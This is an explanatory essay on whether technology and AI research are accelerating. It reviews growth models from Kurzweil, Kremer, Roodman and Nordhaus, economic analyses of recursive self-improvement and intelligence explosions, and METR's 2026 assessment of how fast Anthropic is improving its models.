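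If the rate doubles every decade, total progress grows exponentially, which isn't acceleration in the strict sense. Kurzweil also makes the stronger claim that growth is "double" exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A technology might improve by 10% a year now, 20% a year in a decade and 40% a year in two decades. Such growth accelerates but never reaches infinity on a fixed date. Kurzweil says that growth rates stay finite, and by "Singularity" he means a period when change is too fast for unaided people to follow.

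### How he draws the curves

His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He plotted how many instructions per second each could carry out for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. The line bent upwards because computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

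The doubling time then stopped shrinking. Researchers at Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years for graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Their measure differed somewhat from Kurzweil's, but on his trend the doubling time should have been well under a year by then.

Kurzweil's other well-known chart, in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), covers the whole history of life. He took milestones such as the origin of cells, the first stone tools and the invention of printing from 15 lists, and plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

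Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who compiled one of those lists, objected that the curve depends on which events people choose as milestones. If a historian picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to speed up tenfold at each step. But the historian may simply know more about recent events. A list made the same way in 1500 would have shown history speeding up towards 1500.

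Modis also argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a limit. Kurzweil answers that when one method's S-curve flattens, a new method begins another. He counts five such methods in computing, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. His account fits twentieth-century computing fairly well, but it doesn't guarantee a sixth method, and computing may not be typical of other technologies.

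The wider economy hasn't followed Kurzweil's law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* calculates that, if he was right, real US output should have grown by at least 3.5% a year from about 2002. By 2024, growth had exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

### Growth that rises with size

Population and output are better evidence than milestones, because nobody has to decide which people or goods were important enough to count. Researchers who study their long-run growth often use this equation:

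dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the size of the population or economy, dx/dt is how fast it is growing, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If b is negative, the growth rate falls as x gets larger. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as x gets larger, and x reaches infinity in finite time, which is called hyperbolic growth. The runaway curve 24/(24 − *t*) from the discussion of doubling times is an example with b equal to 1.

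For example, if an economy of size 1 is initially growing at 2% a year and b is 0.5, its size after *t* years is x = 1/(1 − 0.01*t*)². The table compares this economy with one that always grows at 2%.

| Year | Size, hyperbolic | Growth rate, hyperbolic | Size at a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 4% | 2.7 |
| 75 | 16 | 8% | 4.5 |
| 87.5 | 64 | 16% | 5.8 |
| 93.75 | 256 | 32% | 6.5 |
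| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7.4 |

The hyperbolic economy takes 50 years to quadruple the first time, and each later quadrupling takes half as long as the one before. Like any hyperbolic growth equation, this one must fail before the last row of the table.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they used as their article's title. Population followed the curve at first and was slightly above it in the 1970s. But for 2016 the formula gave about 17 billion people, while the actual population was about 7.5 billion.

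The pattern broke in the second half of the twentieth century, when world population's doubling time stopped shrinking. Population took a little over 120 years to grow from one billion to two, which it reached in about 1927. It then took only 47 years to reach four billion, in 1974, and another 48 to reach eight billion, in 2022. The growth rate peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

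Growth in world output has risen and fallen in a similar way. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, about 2% between 1870 and 1913, and nearly 5% between 1950 and 1973. Since then it has grown by roughly 3% a year.

David Roodman (2020) fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman didn't take the date literally, but he thought the model showed that steady growth isn't the natural state of the world economy. In the model, the slow growth of recent decades is bad luck, and bad luck in one decade doesn't make it more likely in the next. But slow decades do tend to follow slow decades, so 2047 is probably too early even if the rest of the model is right.

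Robin Hanson (2000) interpreted much the same record as a series of roughly exponential eras, with the growth rate jumping from one to the next. On his account, the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years or so under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. He cautiously suggested that another jump could come within a century and bring a doubling time measured in days.

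The data can't settle which account is right because figures for output before about 1800 are largely guesswork. But if growth followed a smooth hyperbola, it should already be far above 3% and rising, so the steady growth of the past fifty years counts against that account. Hanson's steps fit this record better, since he expects steady growth between jumps, though two jumps give him little basis for predicting a third.

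### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate. This steadiness is surprising if each invention makes the next one easier.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the amount of growth each researcher produces. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, so its growth rate hardly changed. But keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one now produces less than an eighteenth as much growth.

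They also found research productivity falling in other fields. According to Chicago Booth, the number of researchers had to rise almost 24-fold to sustain progress in corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat. In health care, it rose almost 16-fold while life expectancy climbed by about two years a decade. Across 15,000 American companies, research productivity fell by 9% a year, so the same growth would take about 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier.

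Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether percentage growth per researcher is the right benchmark. Doubling the transistors on Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, meant adding about 2,300, while doubling those on a modern chip means adding billions. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than before, which is a good reason not to call modern researchers unproductive. But acceleration is a claim about growth rates, so Bloom and colleagues chose the right measure for testing it.

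Falling research productivity doesn't by itself slow growth. If productivity halves while the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate stays the same. That is roughly what happened with computer chips, and it suggests that technology kept its pace only because societies kept adding researchers.

### Nordhaus's tests

Economists can also look for early signs of a speed-up. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether cheap computing could make the whole economy grow faster and faster. He defined the singularity as the point where growth passes 20% a year.

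Progress in computing doesn't automatically speed up economic growth. If computers make up 2% of spending and improve by 10% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to growth. Their contribution rises only if they take a larger share of spending or production as they get cheaper. That happens when information can readily replace other things, such as labour and materials. Nordhaus derived one test of this from what consumers buy and six from how firms produce, and applied them to American data.

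| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Goods with fast-falling prices take a growing share of spending | No, their share shrank slightly |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster and faster | No, their price relative to wages fell more slowly after 2000 |
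| Capital grows much faster than output | No, it grew slightly more slowly |
| Information technology and research make up a growing share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Wage growth rises | No, it fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line and found that the singularity was at least about a century away. In his 2021 article, he still concluded that it was "not near".

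The score of five to two is less decisive than it looks. Nordhaus considered the two positive tests perhaps the most useful, because errors in measuring prices hardly affect them. In his simulation, growth takes about 70 years to explode, even though capital improves by 10% a year and replaces labour fairly easily. An economy could therefore be on that path for decades while most of his tests came out negative. Extending past trends also assumes that AI won't change them, which is the point in dispute.

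Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. It dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output, because explosive growth could eventually make each machine produce more, which would lower the ratio. In July 2026 it rated six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, have been rising since long before current AI. It rated growth in output and productivity neutral.

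Another neutral indicator is more directly relevant to self-generating technology. The lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital and how much goes to workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines made machines without human help, owners of capital would receive the whole dollar. Their share has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, was more confident in February. Fortune (2026) reports that he argued a take-off in American productivity was finally visible, after officials cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output grew with so few extra workers, each worker must have produced more. The same article quotes a note by the economist Torsten Slok, who saw no sign of AI yet in employment, productivity or inflation figures. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, a year or two of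 faster productivity growth could be a one-time increase, like the one the United States had in the late 1990s.

### More people, more ideas

Population can explain both the long speed-up and the steady century. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer combined two old ideas. The first is that a larger population invents more, because anyone can have a useful idea and everyone else can copy it. The second is that before modern times, better technology mostly increased the population rather than making people richer, because families had more surviving children when there was more food. Population growth therefore led to more inventions, which in turn allowed the population to grow further.

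Kremer's most striking evidence comes from regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Europe, Asia and Africa together formed the largest region and began with the most people. By 1500 that region had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania, which was much smaller, had very simple tools, and the people of tiny Flinders Island died out. Larger regions also had more plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the whole explanation. Population also doesn't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain when China had many times more people.

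A small model shows how the same rule of invention can produce both records. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of people looking for ideas:

dA/dt = 0.02·L·A^0.5

If L is held fixed, the exponent of 0.5 means that ideas get harder to find, since doubling A raises the flow of new technology by only about 41%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this exponent an elasticity and note that it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But if better technology feeds proportionally more people, L rises in step with A, and the right side becomes 0.02·A^1.5, as in the hyperbolic example. In the table, A and L both start at 1, and the cases differ only in how L changes.

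| Number of people looking for ideas | Technology after 50 years | Technology after 100 years | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with technology | 4 | infinite | rises without limit |
| Grows by 1% a year | 2.7 | 7.4 | stays at 2% |
| Stays the same | 2.3 | 4 | falls from 2% to 1% |

The first row resembles the world until the last century or two. Then birth rates fell as people became richer, first in Europe and later almost everywhere, and extra output no longer sped up population growth. The second row resembles rich countries since then. Their research workforce grew much faster than their population because a rising share of people went to university and into research. That can't continue forever, since the share can't exceed 100%. If the number of researchers stops growing, the model predicts the third row, in which growth slows for lack of people.

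This reading explains why the hyperbola fitted so well for so long and then failed. It also removes much of the support Kurzweil draws from history, because the feedback loop depended on population growth as well as technology.

### If AI could replace the missing researchers

If an AI system could do a researcher's job, economic growth would again increase the number of researchers. A richer economy could buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them, whose ideas would make it richer still. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that this gives a plausible economic case for expecting advanced AI to cause explosive growth, and that forecasts of about 3% growth until 2100 aren't a strong reason to rule it out. The new feedback loop could also run much faster than the old one, because raising and educating a researcher takes more than twenty years,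 while copying a program takes minutes if the chips are available.

The result depends on whether the number of AI researchers rises in step with technology. If their number instead grew by a fixed 10% a year, technological growth in the model would level off at 20% a year, which would still be an extraordinary speed-up. With stronger diminishing returns (an exponent of −1 instead of 0.5), growth would level off at 5%.

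Both figures also assume that AI can do all of the research. Otherwise human researchers remain a bottleneck. In Kremer's model, extra food led to more people without anyone planning it. Adding AI researchers would require investors to keep buying chips, and the resulting discoveries would have to be valuable enough to cover the cost, even though ideas get harder to find in AI research too.

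## When AI research would speed itself up

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI would speed up its own development. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that people would never need to invent anything else. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the "early construction" of such a machine, which puts Good closer to the accelerationists than to many of the people who now quote him as a warning.

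### The step that Good left out

Good assumed that each machine could design a better one, but didn't specify how much better. Suppose a person's ability is 100 and the first machine's is 110. If every machine improves on its designer by 10%, the sequence runs 110, 121, 133 and so on without limit. If each gain is half the size of the one before, it runs 110, 115, 117.5 and never reaches 120. Every machine in the second sequence still designs a better one, but there is no intelligence explosion.

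Gains may shrink because better designers face harder problems, as researchers in chips and crop breeding have found. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A more capable AI would have to find improvements that earlier researchers missed.

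### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues make Good's argument testable by asking whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee it, since the remaining problems might get harder faster than the machines get better. They mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", because some writers use it for any technology that helps to improve itself, which describes nearly all technologies, while Anthropic reserves it for AI that develops its own successor without people.

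The basic model has two main quantities, algorithmic efficiency and capability. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a company needs to train an AI model of a given ability. If new methods let the company train an equally capable model with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. By one measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. Capability is what the trained models can do, and it depends on both efficiency and the computing power used in training.

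Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Directly, the methods that researchers already have make the next improvement easier or harder to find. Indirectly, greater efficiency makes models more capable, and more capable models help researchers to find improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. An effect that passes through two links has the product of their elasticities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

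direct effect + (AI's help × capability gain) > 1

- The direct effect is the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when efficiency is 1% higher and capability is the same.
- AI's help is the percentage change in that flow when capability is 1% higher.
- The capability gain is the percentage change in capability when efficiency is 1% higher.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of efficiency is the flow of improvements divided by the current level of efficiency. If both rise by 1%, the growth rate doesn't change. It increases only if the flow rises by more than the level.

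The table shows two invented cases on either side of steady growth. They differ only in how much AI helps. In all three rows, efficiency first doubles after a year.

| Sum of the effects | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85 | 12 months | 31 months | 16.7 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12 | 12 months | 5.7 months | 7.1 years |

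In the first row, progress slows down even though AI supplies more than half of the total effect. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI makes its researchers more productive even if it has not reached self-sustaining acceleration. In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after about twelve and a half years if the elasticities stayed constant. Because they would change, passing the threshold might bring only a temporary burst of faster progress.

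### How strong the loop is today

To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, or how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. They set it at 1 because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff of leading AI companies and the supply of AI chips. The second is how much efficiency adds to capability. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The third is how much each ECI point adds to research productivity. Nobody has measured this, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product to exceed 1.

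The threshold is about 15% per point. If one point makes research 15% more productive, then 0.065 points make it 1% more productive. That brings another 1% gain in efficiency, which keeps growth steady. If one point raises productivity by more than 15%, growth speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

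Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real figure at 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain from AI tools. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which matches 9% compounded over 16 points. Passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, but they think it is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself.

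The fourfold gain is probably too high, as they acknowledge. It comes from engineers' own estimates, and engineers' work is only part of research, which also needs computing power. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score they use. In a July note from METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the gain is plausibly more than twofold, based on the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day. A gain of exactly twofold would work out at only about 4% per point.

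However, an average over 16 points hides any change along the way. Suppose the first eight points each raised productivity by 3%. To produce a fourfold gain, the last eight must then have raised it by about 15% each, and the loop would have just reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

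The 15% threshold is itself uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one of the estimates they list suggests, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, which the estimated 9% already exceeds. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

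The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 9% is within a factor of two of 15%. Both calculations put the loop below the threshold today, but they imply very different amounts of warning, because a twofold gap could close much sooner than a tenfold one.

### If AI could do all the research

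Eth and Davidson (2025) give a more favourable estimate in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They start from the point where AI can do every part of AI research. A company could then run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, and each doubling of efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many. Progress would keep accelerating on existing hardware if efficiency doubled more than once each time research effort doubled.

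Eth and Davidson think AI research would probably speed itself up. They compared past improvements in software with growth in the number of human researchers, and found that software had probably improved faster. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

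Counting only people may exaggerate the return, because researchers also had more and more chips to experiment with. Suppose efficiency doubles every 12 months and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months. The return then looks like 1.5. But if half of research effort consists of computing power that doubles every seven months, total effort doubles about 1.2 times a year, and the return falls to about 0.84, which is too low for progress to sustain itself.

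Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not be enormous. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that it has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call a runaway loop in automated research plausible and warn that it would leave very little time to notice and fix problems.

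Tadepalli objects to the standard growth model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. This assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work each chip can do on those tasks, and finds that both must improve fast enough for AI research to speed itself up.

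For example, a company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the company can spread human and AI effort evenly across all of them and get the output of 10,000 researchers. Teaching the AI the remaining tasks would not raise output, because the chips would still do the work of only 9,000. Running ten times as many AI researchers without teaching them new tasks would raise output, but each added AI researcher would help less than the last, because people would still have to do the remaining 10%.

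Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent data, and each has to exceed 1. He estimated the return on the share of tasks at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and the return on work per chip at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the uncertainty in each input, 49% of the draws led to a self-sustaining acceleration. The share was 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the 49% applies only if that doesn't run short.

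### Human judgement

The tasks that AI can't do limit how much automating the rest can increase research output. In Tadepalli's model, a company that has automated half its research tasks and has unlimited AI labour can produce at most about six times as much research as its people could alone. With 90% automated, the limit is about 370 times, high enough that the last few human tasks might not hold research back for a while. However, this result depends on AI's work partly making up for a shortage of human work. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.25 instead of the 0.61 that he uses, the limit with 90% automated would be only about 22 times.

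Choosing a question and recognising that an approach has failed are likely to be among the last research tasks left to humans. The evidence on how well AI does them is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and the people who had written the papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they responded badly to feedback and persisted with ideas that were clearly failing. Both results can be right, because making one good decision is easier than running a whole project.

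Agents also seem to run out of ideas sooner than people. METR had them look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the apples within reach and then having no ladder. Spending more on the same agent then achieves little, although a more capable one might find further improvements.

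### Computing power for experiments

Testing a new training method requires chips. If researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, AI researchers can keep speeding up progress without more chips. Otherwise, they eventually spend their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers can replace computing power. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, which means that chips and researchers replace each other easily. When they instead counted how many experiments close to the size of the best current models each company could afford, the elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative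 values make no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

The two results differ because the best models kept getting bigger. A company that grows its computing power tenfold can run no more full-size experiments than before if each one also needs ten times as much computing power. This matters less if small experiments predict the behaviour of large models well.

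Whitfill and Wu think a software-driven explosion is implausible if the lower estimate is right. Adding AI researchers would stop speeding up progress, so progress could accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier to find overall, even as the remaining problems got harder. But in that case, human researchers would already be causing an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that came from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024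 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results would not be distorted, but they could be if the true ratio changed over time.

Eth and Davidson expect researchers to work around a shortage of chips, because more efficient methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same methods also increase what a company gets from its main training run. If the company uses every efficiency gain to train a more capable model, an experiment at the new frontier takes as large a share of its chips as before. Eth and Davidson's answer works only if companies use some of the gains to run more experiments, or can learn what they need from small ones.

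Training time creates a similar choice. A new model can take months to train, and Eth and Davidson suggest that efficiency gains could shorten each run. A company that doubles its efficiency could either train the same model in six weeks instead of three months or train a more capable one in the original three months.

Some improvements also work only when computing power keeps growing. Recent research suggests that new training methods have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better methods stop adding to capability once they need more computing power than the available chips provide, even if automated researchers keep discovering more. A more hopeful explanation, they suggest, is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept buying more chips, and might have found methods that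 suit small ones if the supply had been fixed.

### Data

AI can produce some of its own training data. For example, it can write many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and use them to train the next model. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works best in areas such as mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Running tests on a program is a much quicker check than any available for a company's ten-year strategy.

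Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data will slow AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite two arguments. One is that most better methods let models learn more from existing data, so data need not run short. The other is that most of the apparent progress in methods comes from better data. If the second is right, some gains won't recur, because a company can filter the junk out of a dataset only once. But AI systems may help build the practice exercises that later models train on, which would ease the shortage.

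### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback loop that speeds up AI research requires only the abilities used in that research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. AI might rapidly get better at making its own training more efficient while improving slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Training efficiency would then accelerate, but economic growth would not.

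They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because computers already do well on problems with a clear measure of success. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also concerns well-specified tasks. Narrow progress could still become broad. An AI that is good only at optimising training might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where examples are scarce.

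Acceleration may also be confined to one part of AI research. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power on each of two processes. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the run needs 55% as much computing power as before. A hundredfold improvement lowers that to 50.5%, and no further work on that process can bring it below half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up while AI works through the problems it is good at and then slows until it learns to handle the others.

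### When profits pay for the chips

The discussion so far has held the stock of chips fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. This is Land's loop between profit and machines, with a measurable elasticity for each link. This economic loop can keep progress accelerating even when the loop inside AI research is too weak to do so alone, and it eases the shortage of computing power for experiments.

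Companies are already spending this way, although much of the money comes from investors who expect future revenue. The loop is slower than one made only of software, because data centres must be built and connected to the power grid. It also gives the public more chances to interfere. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Because customers mostly pay for broad capabilities, an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities might not earn enough to buy more chips.

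### Whose improvement it is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is, since something has to signal what counts as better and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. He doubts that current models can do this equally well at every stage of their own development. Copies of one model also share its training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares a sealed loop to microphone feedback, which turns into noise as it gets louder.

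He quotes a survey by Mingguang Chen and two colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which treats every such loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". The survey ranks these signals by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Self-improvement has worked best where the signal was strongest.

People at AI companies still set research priorities and budgets, but they could hand some of those decisions over to AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain imagines people asking each new AI to refine the definition of "better". He thinks this shows how different later generations of AI might become and how hard it would be to start such a process.

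AI doesn't need a self to meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues assume a constant amount of human labour rather than none. If better models made human researchers productive enough, progress could accelerate while those researchers chose every goal. Salvaggio's objection matters to the condition only if good signals are scarce. In that case, each extra ECI point will add less to researchers' productivity as they run out of problems whose answers a computer can check.

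His objection is stronger against the idea that technology needs less and less human direction as it develops, because faster progress is no evidence that people have stopped directing it. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, applies a similar distinction to policy. It supports laws that prevent AI from controlling the development of its successors without real human oversight, but warns against rules that treat every use of AI in AI research as a step towards losing control.

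## How fast AI is improving and how much AI contributes

AI progress can speed up without any help from AI, for example if a company starts buying chips faster, hires more researchers or discovers a better way to train its models. Anyone who claims that AI is speeding up its own development therefore has to show both that the pace has risen and that AI caused the increase. Public data are mostly about the pace. The most detailed evidence about the cause comes from inside one company, Anthropic, and the public can't see most of it.

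### What public models show

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises about 4.5 points when training efficiency doubles. A steady rise in points therefore corresponds to exponential growth, and progress accelerates in the strict sense only if models gain more points per year than before.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rate has changed little since. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

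METR measures progress by the length of the tasks models can do. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Progress has also accelerated by this measure. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are nearer four months.

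That speed-up may have come from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold by taking 9% from other uses. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can at most double it without buying more chips.

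METR's figures can't yet show whether that slowdown has come. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon as "at least 16 hours". It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is beyond them, so a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours.

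Revenue trends can also mislead, because an industry's total revenue can grow faster each year even when no company's growth rate rises. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. For example, if a company that earns $90 million grows threefold each year and one that earns $10 million grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

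### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models and why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

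METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

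The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

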